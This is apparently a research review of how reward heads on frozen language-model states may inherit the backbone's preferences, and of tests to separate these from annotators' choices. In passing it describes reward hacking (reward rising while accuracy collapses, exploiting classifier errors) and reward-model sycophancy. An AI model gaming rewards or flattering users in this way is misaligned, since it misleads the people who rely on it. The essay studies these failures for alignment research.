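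The instructions in the prompt can greatly change how the endogenous reward ranks responses. In a test on preferences from four fields, the reward matched 77% of the academic labels when the prompt described academic standards, but only 30% when it described entertainment. Whoever writes the prompt therefore strongly influences whose preferences the reward expresses.

### The theorem about training on it

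Li and colleagues also prove that training on the endogenous reward tightens the limit on how far a model can fall short of the "expert" whose text it learned to imitate. Let H be the length of the reply in tokens, and e the largest gap between the log probabilities that the model and the expert give to any token in any context. Apart from constants, the imitating model's average true reward is at most H²e below the expert's. After reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward, the shortfall is at most He. For a reply of 100 tokens, the second limit is about 100 times tighter. The first limit grows faster with length because an imitator's early mistakes lead it into unfamiliar text, where it makes more of them.

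A tighter limit on the error does not guarantee a smaller error, but the theorem's assumption about the expert is a more important weakness. The theorem requires the expert to be optimal for the true reward plus an entropy bonus, so that it writes better replies exponentially more often. For a base model, the expert is everyone whose text went into pretraining. The assumption then defines better replies as the ones these people write more often, so if people online bluff more often than they admit ignorance, the "true reward" favours bluffing.

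Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, using a fixed copy of the same model as the scorer. Its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1% to 22.8%, and the smallest was on AIME 2024, from 19.0% to 20.4%. This reward also gave less weight to later tokens, this time with no minimum, so the hundredth token counted 0.6% as much as the first. In a solution of several hundred tokens, the final answer contributed almost nothing to the reward directly. The model may have learned to set out solutions in a more orderly way. In the paper's example, the original model drifts into Python code, while the trained one gives a short solution.

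### Three outcomes of training

The effect of a reward equal to a × log(old probability) depends on what else the developer includes in the objective.

Training on this reward with an entropy bonus of weight a leaves the model unchanged. The best new model gives each reply a probability proportional to exp(reward / a), which is the probability the old model gave it. Li and colleagues derived the reward by asking what reward would make the old model optimal under this objective.

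With a penalty of weight b for leaving the old model, the penalised formula multiplies each old probability by exp(reward / b). That factor is the old probability to the power a/b, so

new probability = (old probability)^(1 + a/b) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Likely replies become likelier and unlikely ones rarer.

With neither a bonus nor a penalty, the new model always writes the most likely reply. A second round changes nothing because that reply is still the most likely. This matches Li and colleagues' claim that repeating the procedure brings no further improvement. Their experiment did include a penalty, but b was only 0.01. If a is 1 and the reward is the plain log probability, the power is 101, and the result once training is complete is almost the same as with no penalty.

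Suppose a equals b, so the power is 2, and the old model writes A 60% of the time and B 40%. Squaring gives 0.36 and 0.16, and after rescaling the new model writes A 69% of the time and B 31%. What happens next depends on whether the developer updates the scorer, the reference model in the penalty, or both:

| Round | Both fixed | One updated | Both updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69/31 | 69/31 | 69/31 |
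| 2 | 69/31 | 77/23 | 84/16 |
| 3 | 69/31 | 84/16 | 96/4 |

If the scorer and the reference both stay fixed, training has a definite end point, however long it runs. If the developer updates both, the power doubles every round and B soon disappears. If the developer updates only the scorer, the fixed reference can still stop the sharpening, provided a is smaller than b. If a is half of b, the power approaches 2 and the model never goes beyond a 69/31 split.

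Sharpening is sometimes useful. If an aligned model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, squaring the probabilities raises that to 99.7%, which most developers would welcome. But on a question where reasonable people differ, the same step suppresses the less common view.

### How strong the human part must be

A reward head fitted to annotators' choices adds a human part to the reward. In the example with a = b, the inherited part is 0.405b higher for A than for B. The human part must be 0.405b higher for B to keep the model at 60/40, 0.811b higher to reach an even split, and 1.216b higher to reverse the proportions to 40/60.

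Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if b is 1, a human part of 0.405 means that annotators pick B 60% of the time. Training on their choices would bring the model to an even split if the reward had no inherited part. Because it has one, the model goes on writing A 60% of the time, and someone who measured it before and after training could conclude that the annotators had no effect.

This balance is unstable when the developer updates both the scorer and the reference. After five rounds, the model writes A 89% of the time if the human part favours B by 0.35b, but only 27% of the time if it favours B by 0.45b. A modest error in measuring what people want could therefore determine which reply the model ends up writing more often.

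The inherited part can be large for long replies. If the tokens of one 200-token reply are on average 10% more probable than those of another, the log probabilities differ by 19, and the human part would need to differ by 19b in the other direction to cancel this. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens reduces the required difference to about 0.1b. A real head on hidden states doesn't explicitly add the log probability to its score, so the calculation applies to the extent that the head gives higher scores to replies the model already considers probable.

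### When the likeliest answer is the right one

Training on a model's own probabilities can't add information about the world, but it can make better use of what the model has learned. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They argue that computing the probability of a given reply is easy, while finding the likeliest of all possible replies can be extremely hard. A model may therefore recognise good answers that it rarely writes. In tests covering seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 replies per question and keeping the likeliest often beat the standard shortcut of taking the likeliest token at each step.

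Sharpening helps when correct answers are more likely than wrong ones. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines the gap as the average log probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones. Raising the power changes accuracy at a rate of P × (1 − P) × gap, where P is the current accuracy, so accuracy falls if the gap is negative. If P is 50% and the gap is 0.4, raising the power by 0.1 adds about one percentage point.

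Findings differ on how much sharpening achieves in practice. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that sampling from a base model's sharpened probabilities, without any training, roughly matched a leading reinforcement learning method on reasoning. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that the recent sampling methods it examined do not reach the intended sharpened distribution and behave more like a search guided by likelihood. Training a model to match that distribution accurately gave only modest gains, which varied between models. Choosing the best of several samples did as well or better.

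Longer training on such rewards tends to make the model worse. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using five rewards computed from the model as it changed. One rewarded answers that matched the model's own most common answer. At first, this worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding a reply's raw probability produced very short replies, because every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards averaged over tokens encouraged repetition instead.

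By default, these runs had neither a penalty nor an entropy bonus, so by the calculation above, the model should settle on one answer. That answer can start out in a minority of samples. On one problem, the most common answer rose from 12.7% of samples to 99.8% within 50 steps. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time, the model became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong, on 22 of them.

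The model collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems, but not when trained on 128 or fewer. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong, and training on them still improved its accuracy on two separate mathematics tests. Since a Qwen model can improve at mathematics even when the reward favours wrong answers, Li and colleagues' gains are weaker evidence for the quality of their reward than they appear.

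### Triviality bias in writing

A writing task has no correct answer that the most likely text could match. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) use the term "triviality bias" for what happens when training rewards the probability of each token. They prove that without regularisation, the policy that maximises this reward always picks the most likely token, so the text becomes predictable and repetitive in style.

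Three language models picked the best-written sentences in 10,000 texts, and those sentences scored slightly lower on the plain endogenous reward than ordinary ones (−1.11 against −1.08). The judges were models rather than human readers, but the result fits the idea that good writing is often less predictable.

Their correction adds a second term, log(specialist probability / generalist probability). The generalist is the model before fine-tuning on high-quality writing, and the specialist is the model afterwards. This ratio is an implicit reward, so it favours whatever the model learned from the fine-tuning texts. They multiply this term by (1 − p)^λ, where p is the specialist's probability for the token and λ is a positive constant, so the correction shrinks for tokens that were already almost certain.

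| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Long texts | Story and text continuation | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on good writing | 83.1 | 85.8 | 63.1 |
| Then trained on the plain reward | 84.5 | 84.7 | 64.6 |
| Then trained on the corrected reward | 86.3 | 86.4 | 67.8 |

The plain reward still beat fine-tuning alone on eight of nine writing benchmarks, so triviality bias did not ruin the model in these runs. One reason may be that even the plain version compared each group of the model's texts with a reference text from the dataset. Training also penalized the model for moving too far from its reference model. When Wang and colleagues removed the plain reward and kept only the correction, the score on long texts fell to 76.2, so the model's own probabilities evidently help keep the text coherent.

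After the correction, the preference comes from the people who selected the fine-tuning texts rather than from the model's general habits. A developer may want this, but the reward still includes no reader's judgment of the new texts.

### Rewards from hidden states

A reward read from hidden states can bring in more outside information than one based on the model's own probabilities, because somebody has to label examples to fit the head. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) fitted a small classifier to the hidden states of Huginn-3.5B, a model that repeats part of its computation 32 times before it answers. The labels recorded whether the final answer was correct. They then used the classifier's estimate of correctness as a reward for choosing among several attempts.

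Their algorithm leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws attempts from the original model, picks one at random and accepts it with probability exp((r − highest r) / b), repeating the last two steps until it has accepted enough. With b = 0.2 and a highest score of 0.9, an attempt that scores 0.9 is always accepted, and one that scores 0.5 is accepted 14% of the time. The accepted attempts follow the same penalised formula as RLHF. With b close to zero, the algorithm would always take the top-scoring attempt, and Du and colleagues warn that this would exploit the classifier's errors.

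On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Huginn's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 38.5%, compared with 33.3% for a majority vote among its answers. On SVAMP, another set of mathematics problems, it rose only from 51.7% to 53.8%, although the classifier separated correct from incorrect attempts almost perfectly. An accurate classifier again did not guarantee a large gain from selection, perhaps because Huginn usually got either all or none of its attempts at a given problem right. The method gave larger gains on some ordinary language models. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on SVAMP rose from 47.3% to 77.6%, compared with 59.8% for a majority vote.

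Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims, using reinforcement learning with probes on hidden states as the reward. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's text and estimates which are false. The model then keeps, withdraws or corrects each suspect claim, and another pair of probes scores the withdrawals and corrections. These reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma while a second copy trains.

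Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels and could search the web, so the reward contained facts from outside Gemma, along with any errors in Gemini's judgment. The reward also included two scores that the original Gemma gave in words, one for whether a reply was legible and one for whether it was on topic, so on those two qualities Gemma learned from its own earlier standards.

After 360 training steps, the complete system made 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model writing more accurately on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the text more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The complete system generated 32 candidate corrections for each suspect claim and used the probes to help choose one. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final evaluation, so part of the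 improvement could be closer agreement with Gemini. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this.

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per reply, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not achieve the reduction by saying less. Gemini preferred its replies to the original model's 50.9% of the time. The reward probes selected corrections about equally well from the trained model's states and from the original's, so in this run, 360 training steps had not changed the states enough to make the old probes useless.

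Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818 for the first 300 steps, while the researchers estimate that using Gemini each time would have cost $344,064. The probes also selected better corrections than Gemma's written grades did, by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 candidates. Similarly, the probe on Qwen 3 0.6B had outperformed that model's own judgments.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) likewise uses a scorer that reads a model's internal signals, in this case the sizes of its attention heads' outputs. The scorer is frozen so that the reward function does not change while the models are learning.

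Freezing the scorer prevents the runaway sharpening in the last column of the table above, but it doesn't remove the initial bias. If the original states lead the scorer to rate cautious replies higher than the annotators do, it will reward caution throughout training. Refitting the head on the changing model can adapt it to new kinds of reply. But if the new pairs come from the head's own rankings, as in the method of Huang, Xia and colleagues described at the start, the old bias can enter the new labels.

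### Bringing in outside information

Li and colleagues acknowledge that an endogenous reward could reinforce a model's biases. They suggest using it for frequent feedback and adding occasional corrections from people or fixed rules.

For mathematics and code, the most reliable correction is to check the outcome. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what the model finds natural. He and colleagues tried a weaker version of this check on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Training the model on its own verdicts about its solutions worked much better than training it on its confidence. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters went from just above 60% accuracy to over 80%. The researchers class this reward as external because checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding a solution, but the verdict still comes from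 the model. No comparable check exists for whether a reply is too blunt or gives enough weight to freedom.

A developer can also read the reward from an independent backbone. The new probabilities are then proportional to the old ones times the other model's probabilities to the power a/b. With a = b, a model at 60/40 moves to an even split if the other model is at 40/60. But if the other model is at 70/30, the result is 78/22, which is more lopsided than the 69/31 produced by reading the reward from the model itself. A different backbone therefore helps only where its leanings differ from the model's, and models from different companies are often trained on some of the same web text and synthetic data. A different backbone also adds its own leanings, such as those that separate Gemma from Llama.

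Fresh human labels are the only one of these remedies that directly measures what people want, but they are more informative if the developer collects them before the model sharpens. If annotators compare two random replies from a model at 60/40, they see one A and one B in 48% of comparisons. At 84/16 the figure is 28%, and at 96/4 only about 7%. The remaining comparisons are between two replies of the same kind, so they don't show which kind people prefer. A developer who waits will need several times as many labels to learn the same thing, unless the comparisons deliberately include replies that the model has stopped writing.

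## Tests that separate the annotators' preferences from the model's

A head's overall accuracy can't show whose preferences it has learned, because the annotators' preferences match the backbone's on many pairs. The tests in this section separate the two by examining pairs where the preferences differ, changing the labels, changing the backbone, or removing information from the frozen states. Most published versions of these tests used reward models trained end to end, so several are still proposals for heads on frozen backbones.

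### Conflict pairs

A conflict pair is one where the annotators preferred one reply and the backbone's own choice is the other. Suppose the backbone's choice matches the annotators' on 70% of held-out pairs, and two heads each predict the annotators' choices with 65% accuracy:

| Pairs | Share | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone and annotators agree | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| Conflict pairs | 30% | 30% | 65% |
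| All pairs | 100% | 65% | 65% |

Only Head 1 follows the backbone model. It matches the backbone's choice on 77% of all pairs, while Head 2 matches it on 56%. A head that copied the backbone exactly would score 70% overall, higher than either head.

The test needs three sets of choices, from the annotators, the backbone and the head. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) makes a similar comparison by treating reward models and language models as annotators alongside the human ones. The backbone's choice is the hardest to define. A researcher can ask an aligned model which reply is better, or compare the probabilities the model gives the two replies, which also works for base models. These methods can disagree, and stated verdicts may be useless in small models. Qwen 3 0.6B's verdicts on HH-RLHF were at chance, so the pairs where it disagreed with the annotators would be close to a random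 half of the data.

A head can have low accuracy on conflict pairs without having inherited anything from the backbone, because annotators make mistakes. Suppose each label departs from the majority view 20% of the time and the backbone independently matches the majority 90% of the time. The labels and the backbone then conflict on 26% of pairs, usually because the label departs from the majority. A head that had learned the majority view perfectly would match the labels on 97% of agreement pairs and only 31% of conflict pairs, much like Head 1.

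Errors on this scale are plausible. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared replies from HH-RLHF and agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. On some trials, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it and asked them to justify the choice. They missed 91% of these swaps.

Some developers assume that the labels are wrong when a reward model disagrees with them. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels, flipped the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that the model contradicted, and used the result as ground truth. Direct preference optimization worked better with the flipped labels than with the originals. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also improved a reward model by flipping labels it identified as incorrect. But if the first reward model inherited a leaning from its backbone, flipping the labels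 adds that leaning to the data. Many disagreements also aren't mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) that most disagreements between annotators came from factors such as unclear requests or differing tastes in style.

Two additions make the test much more convincing. First, several new annotators can judge the conflict pairs. In the example with noisy labels, their majority would overturn 69% of the original labels, and the head would then appear accurate. Second, another head can be fitted to the same labels using a text encoder unrelated to the backbone. On the conflict pairs, this second head should do about as badly as the first if noisy labels explain the low accuracy, and better if inheritance does.

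Researchers can also construct conflict pairs by editing one feature of a reply, because features are confounded in natural pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared preference models with people on such pairs and found that the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

### SEAL: where a reward model resists its labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published analysis of conflict pairs. It compares two open reward models from OpenAssistant, both built on DeBERTa, a 435-million-parameter language model. One was trained on three datasets covering summaries, web answers and instructions, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. Training on HH-RLHF raised agreement with its labels from 57% to 74%. *SEAL* calls the remaining 26% "alignment resistance". It measures this on the 160,800 pairs of the training set, so the model failed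 to fit these labels even though it had trained on them.

They also had GPT-4 Turbo label each reply as helpful or not and harmless or not, and derived its preference in each pair from those labels:

| Reward model's ranking | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the annotators only after HH-RLHF | 26% | 74% |
| Matched them both times | 48% | 86% |
| Contradicted them both times | 18% | 34% |
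| Matched them only before HH-RLHF | 8% | 47% |

Where the reward model disagreed with the annotators both times, GPT-4 Turbo also tended to disagree with them. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in 73% of pairs, so these agreement rates can only cover the pairs where it had a preference.

GPT-4 Turbo is not this reward model's backbone, so the result isn't direct evidence that the reward model inherited its preferences from it. Two separately trained models might agree with each other and disagree with the annotators because the annotators were wrong, or because both models learned similar ideas of helpfulness from similar pretraining text. Revel and colleagues find evidence of ambiguous pairs in the dataset and suggest that the models share a representation, but they could not test the latter without the pretraining data.

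SEAL's other measure, feature imprint, estimates how much each feature adds to the reward. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark 19 features in every reply and fitted

reward = constant for the request + sum of (imprint × feature) + error

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 without HH-RLHF and 2.09 with it. So a harmless reply scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one with the same other features, in a model whose rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The HH-RLHF pairs apparently reversed the model's treatment of harmlessness, but only weakened a reward for eloquence that it had acquired earlier, from DeBERTa or from the other three datasets.

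The reward was also sensitive to tone. When a language model rewrote 1% of the pairs without changing their helpfulness or harmlessness labels, agreement with the annotators fell by three points. Changes in how positive a reply sounded predicted some of the new errors.

### Relabelling

If labels determine a head's ranking, changing them should change the ranking. For a linear head on frozen states, the result of reversing every label is known in advance. Reversing a label flips the sign of the difference between the two states, so the weights −w give the same loss that w gave before, and the penalty is unchanged because it depends on squared weights. The head therefore fits the reversed labels as well as the original ones, for any number of pairs and however strongly the backbone is biased toward one ranking.

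Comparing how much data a head needs to fit each set of labels can't help with a full reversal either. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) makes such a comparison for whole language models, and calls a model elastic if a dataset much smaller than the one used to align it can return it close to its original behaviour. But a linear head fitted from scratch has no earlier preferences to return to.

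When groups care about different things, the amount of data each group's head needs does indicate how strongly the backbone encodes each quality. In the earlier ridge example, accuracy has scale 1, politeness has scale 3, and the penalty corresponds to λ = 1 at 100 pairs. A head for a group that cares only about politeness recovers 90% of the true weight from 100 pairs, while a head for a group that cares only about accuracy needs 900 pairs to do the same. A head for a group that dislikes politeness would also need only 100, so the comparison can't show whether the backbone favours a quality.

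*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) models each person h's reward as a set of shared features weighted by a personal vector w_h. A researcher could use the same method to compare two groups by fitting w_A and w_B on frozen states to their choices on the same pairs. The replies and states would be identical, so any difference between w_A and w_B must come from the groups' choices. Similarities between the two heads could come from shared human preferences or from the backbone. If the heads still rank replies the same way on held-out pairs where the groups disagree, the states probably don't represent what the groups disagree about, or there are too few labels to learn it.

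Another option is to reverse the labels on only some subjects. Suppose the original annotators preferred cautious replies everywhere, and a researcher reverses the labels for every request that isn't about medicine. If the frozen states represent medical caution separately from other caution, a head can fit both the medical requests and the rest. If they represent only caution in general, the head's accuracy will fall on at least one of the two groups. Poor accuracy would show a limit in what the states represent, which isn't necessarily a preference of the model.

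Random changes to labels are less informative, and accuracy is a poor measure of their effect. Wu swapped the labels on up to half of the HH-RLHF training pairs and trained reward models on DeBERTa and Gemma 2 2B. With 30% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 4.5 points. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise found that accuracy hardly changes until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped. Random swaps mostly shrink the weights without changing their direction. If a share q of labels is swapped, the average of the labelled differences is multiplied by 1 − 2q, or 0.4 at 30%, which leaves the ranking of replies mostly unchanged. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies is more sensitive. Wu found that it halved at 16% swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma, while the 1 − 2q formula gives 25%.

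In Wu's experiment, swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the labels on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Two groups of annotators who disagree only on pairs with small gaps could therefore produce quite different heads.

Swapping half the labels removes all preference information, but Wu found that the scores still tended to rise with length (a rank correlation of 0.39). Repeating the shuffle many times would help to explain this. Every random labelling is as likely as its exact reverse, so linear heads fitted from scratch should favour long replies as often as short ones. A consistent preference for length across shuffles would have to come from something other than the labels, such as the starting weights of a model trained end to end.

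### Crossing backbones with label sets

A crossed design changes the backbone and the labels independently. A researcher takes one set of pairs with labels from two groups, and fits a head for each combination of backbone and group. Because the scale of each head's scores is arbitrary, the researcher needs a comparable measure, such as the average gap between a cautious and a blunt reply to the same request, divided by the spread of that head's gaps on a fixed set of pairs. SEAL's imprints would also work after similar scaling. The results might be:

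| | Group A's labels | Group B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Backbone 2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Changing the labels from B to A raises the score by 1.0 on either backbone (the label effect), and changing from backbone 2 to backbone 1 raises it by 0.8 with either group's labels (the backbone effect), so the two effects do not interact. The two rows would be the same if only the labels determined the score, and the two columns would be the same if only the backbone did. Here, group B seems to favour caution slightly on one backbone and to dislike it on the other, though its choices were identical.

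If the last cell were 0.2 instead of −0.6, the labels would make a difference of 1.0 on backbone 1 but only 0.2 on backbone 2. One explanation would be that backbone 2 encodes caution too weakly for the head to use.

The design can't detect a leaning that both backbones share. If their pretraining text shifted each by 0.5 towards caution, all four scores would rise by 0.5 and both effects would stay the same. The backbone effect also combines the effects of pretraining, alignment training, size and architecture. Using the base and aligned versions of one model as the two backbones would isolate the effect of alignment training, as the base-probe protocol does for a model's own behaviour.

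Christian and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test by training whole reward models on Llama and Gemma. Their two preference datasets differed in replies as well as labels, and they had only one final model for each combination of base model and dataset. Linear heads take little compute to train, so researchers can refit them many times for each combination on resampled pairs. The fitting procedure may add little variation. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, choosing among 540 combinations of training settings changed a head's benchmark accuracy by only 0.03 points.

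*One Bias After Another* (ICML 2026) provides part of another crossed comparison. It tested how often reward models score a correct mathematics solution above an incorrect one, first with a concise correct solution and then with one two to three times as long. The extra length lowered accuracy by 25.0 points for Ai2's reward model on Llama 3.1 8B and by 7.5 points for Skywork's on the same base family. Skywork's model on Qwen3-8B, from the same training pipeline, lost 13.9 points. In these three models, changing the developer's data and methods affected the drop more than changing the backbone did, but the comparison lacks the fourth combination, Ai2's pipeline on Qwen3.

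The same paper measured whether rewards rise with how probable a language model finds a reply, compared with a panel of other models. If reward models inherited a taste for text that their own backbone finds natural, each Skywork model should have the higher correlation with its own family:

| Probability from | Skywork on Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.19 | 0.17 |
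| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Both reward models correlate more with Llama, by the same amount. All five reward models in the study, including an old one built on DeBERTa, correlated most with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This suggests that the correlations come more from the preference data, or from some real quality of the replies, than from the backbone. It also counts against the earlier suggestion that reward models inherit values by rewarding text to which their own backbone assigns high probability, although these models could still have inherited values unrelated to style.

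The nearest published result on heads for frozen models is from Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, the third version of the Ouro study. With the same human labels and version 2's procedure, linear probes scored 55.5% on base Ouro, 56.5% on the Thinking model and 57.0% on a version trained with reinforcement learning. Only the difference between the base and reinforcement-learning versions was statistically distinguishable from zero. The comparison covers the heads' accuracy but not how they rank replies.

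### Control tasks, untrained backbones and text encoders

A head may be accurate because it has memorised superficial patterns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They fitted probes to predict whether words were nouns, verbs and so on from the states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control:

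| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do the real task equally well, but the largest could have done much of it by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

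The method needs adapting for preferences. If each pair gets its own random label, no head can do better than 50% on new pairs, whatever it has memorised. A better control would assign a random number to every opening word and label as "preferred" the reply whose opening word has the higher number. That rule is arbitrary but holds for new pairs. If a head learns it about as well as it learns people's choices, its accuracy on those choices is weak evidence that it has learned anything deeper than wording. Nobody appears to have run this control on preference heads. Gupta and colleagues shuffled labels in one check of their probes on base models, and AUROC fell from between 0.52 and 0.61 to about 0.50, but their labels recorded a model's behaviour.

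Control tasks remain a standard baseline, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as one. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve Hewitt and Liang's control task without learning any weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the language model had random weights, so this accuracy depends on the model's states as well as the probe. Most importantly here, high selectivity would show that a head had learned something general about preferences, but not whose preferences they were.

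Changing what the head reads is more useful for that question. An untrained backbone has the same architecture but random weights, so a head on its states can use only surface features of the text, such as its length and words. A head on a plain text encoder can also use the text's meaning. If both heads do much worse than one on the trained backbone, the backbone's training supplied something useful. If the encoder's head does as well as the trained backbone's, as BGE's results suggest it might, the score needn't reflect the backbone's own values. The encoder isn't neutral either, because it was also pretrained on text.

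Simple rules make a good lower baseline. In version 3 of the Ouro study, Kirin reports that choosing the longer reply, or the one with the larger state vector, matched between 51.8% and 52.9% of human choices. The linear probe matched 61.5%, so it uses more than length, although Kirin notes that these results don't measure how much it also relies on length. Version 2 had reported 56.5% for the probe, mainly because its test cut off the ends of long conversations.

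### Removing a direction and refitting

If a head's score depends on a particular feature, a researcher can remove the feature from the states and see what changes. *One Bias After Another* estimates a direction p, of length 1, by subtracting the average state of one kind of reply from that of another, such as direct answers from hedged ones. It then replaces each state h with

h − (p·h) × p

which has no component along p. With the reward head unchanged, the new score is w·h − (w·p) × (p·h), so the correction removes exactly what the head had been taking from that direction.

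The study applied this to five finished reward models, and its results on length show how differently they can respond. The table gives the share of mathematics questions on which each model scored the correct solution higher:

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Long, before | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
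| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |

DeBERTa's 83.7% came almost entirely from rewarding length, and without that bias the model couldn't recognise correct solutions. The newer models penalised length, and correcting for this recovered most of the accuracy they had lost on long solutions.

Hedging gave a similar result. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the correction removed nearly all of that penalty. It also weakened the models' preference for correct answers stated directly. On one set of mathematics questions, Skywork's Llama model always scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one before the correction, but only 59.9% of the time afterwards. With the corrections for length, position, hedging and stated confidence combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

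Sycophancy was harder to remove. Even on questions they could answer correctly, the reward models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. For Skywork's Qwen3-8B model on one benchmark, the correction lowered this rate from 36.5% to 16.0%. But the correction also made the model less likely to accept a user's correct suggestion when its own answer was wrong, lowering that rate from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction that encodes agreement with the user evidently also encodes useful information.

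Removing a direction shows that the score depends on it, but not whether that dependence comes from the annotators' preferences or the backbone's. To separate them, a researcher could fit a probe to the backbone's choices, remove the probe's direction from all the states, and refit the reward head on the human labels. If the original head relied on the backbone's preferences, the new one should do better on conflict pairs and worse on agreement pairs. If the original head learned the annotators' preferences from other features, accuracy should change little on either kind of pair. The result will be hard to interpret where human preferences and the backbone's overlap, because removing the direction then removes part of both.

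Refitting matters because a feature can lie along several directions. *One Bias After Another* checked this by removing one direction and training a new classifier to detect the same feature. For length in Ai2's model, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, about chance. In Skywork's smallest model it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so a refitted reward head could have recovered much of the information. The study did not refit the reward heads.

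### Published tests and a minimal protocol

| Test | On frozen heads | On whole reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict pairs | Proposal only | Revel and colleagues, with GPT-4 Turbo in place of the backbone |
| Relabelling | Different training pairs, but not two groups' labels on the same pairs (*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*) | Random and targeted swaps (Wu) |
| Crossed design | One label set on three versions of Ouro (Kirin) | Two backbones and two data sources (Christian and colleagues) |
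| Baselines | Length and vector size (Kirin), text encoders; the opening-word control is a proposal | DeBERTa and Gemma trained on random labels (Wu) |
| Direction removal | Proposal only for a refitted reward head | Existing heads left unchanged (*One Bias After Another*) |

Someone with one backbone and one preference dataset can still run a useful set of tests:

1. Split the data by request and fit a linear head with no constant term to the differences between replies, after the usual checks for order, leakage and truncation.
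2. Record the backbone's own choice on every held-out pair. When asking for a verdict, use both orders and set aside pairs where the answer changes. For a base model, compare the average log probability per token.
3. Report the head's accuracy separately for agreement and conflict pairs. With 1,000 held-out pairs and 30% conflicts, the standard error on the conflict pairs is just under three points, small enough to tell 30% from 65%.
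4. Fit the same kind of head to a text encoder's vectors and to reply length alone, and report the same two figures for each.
5. Ask at least three new people to judge 100 or more of the conflict pairs without seeing the old labels or the model's choices, and score both heads against their majority.
6. Reverse the labels on one subject, refit the head, and measure accuracy separately on that subject and on the rest.

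Steps 3 to 5 matter most. If the backbone's head does worse than the encoder's on conflict pairs, and the new annotators confirm the old labels, the backbone is probably shifting the score away from what people chose. If both heads do equally badly and the new annotators overturn many of the labels, the labels are more likely the problem. A second backbone would be the most useful addition, because it would allow the researcher to run the crossed design with existing labels.
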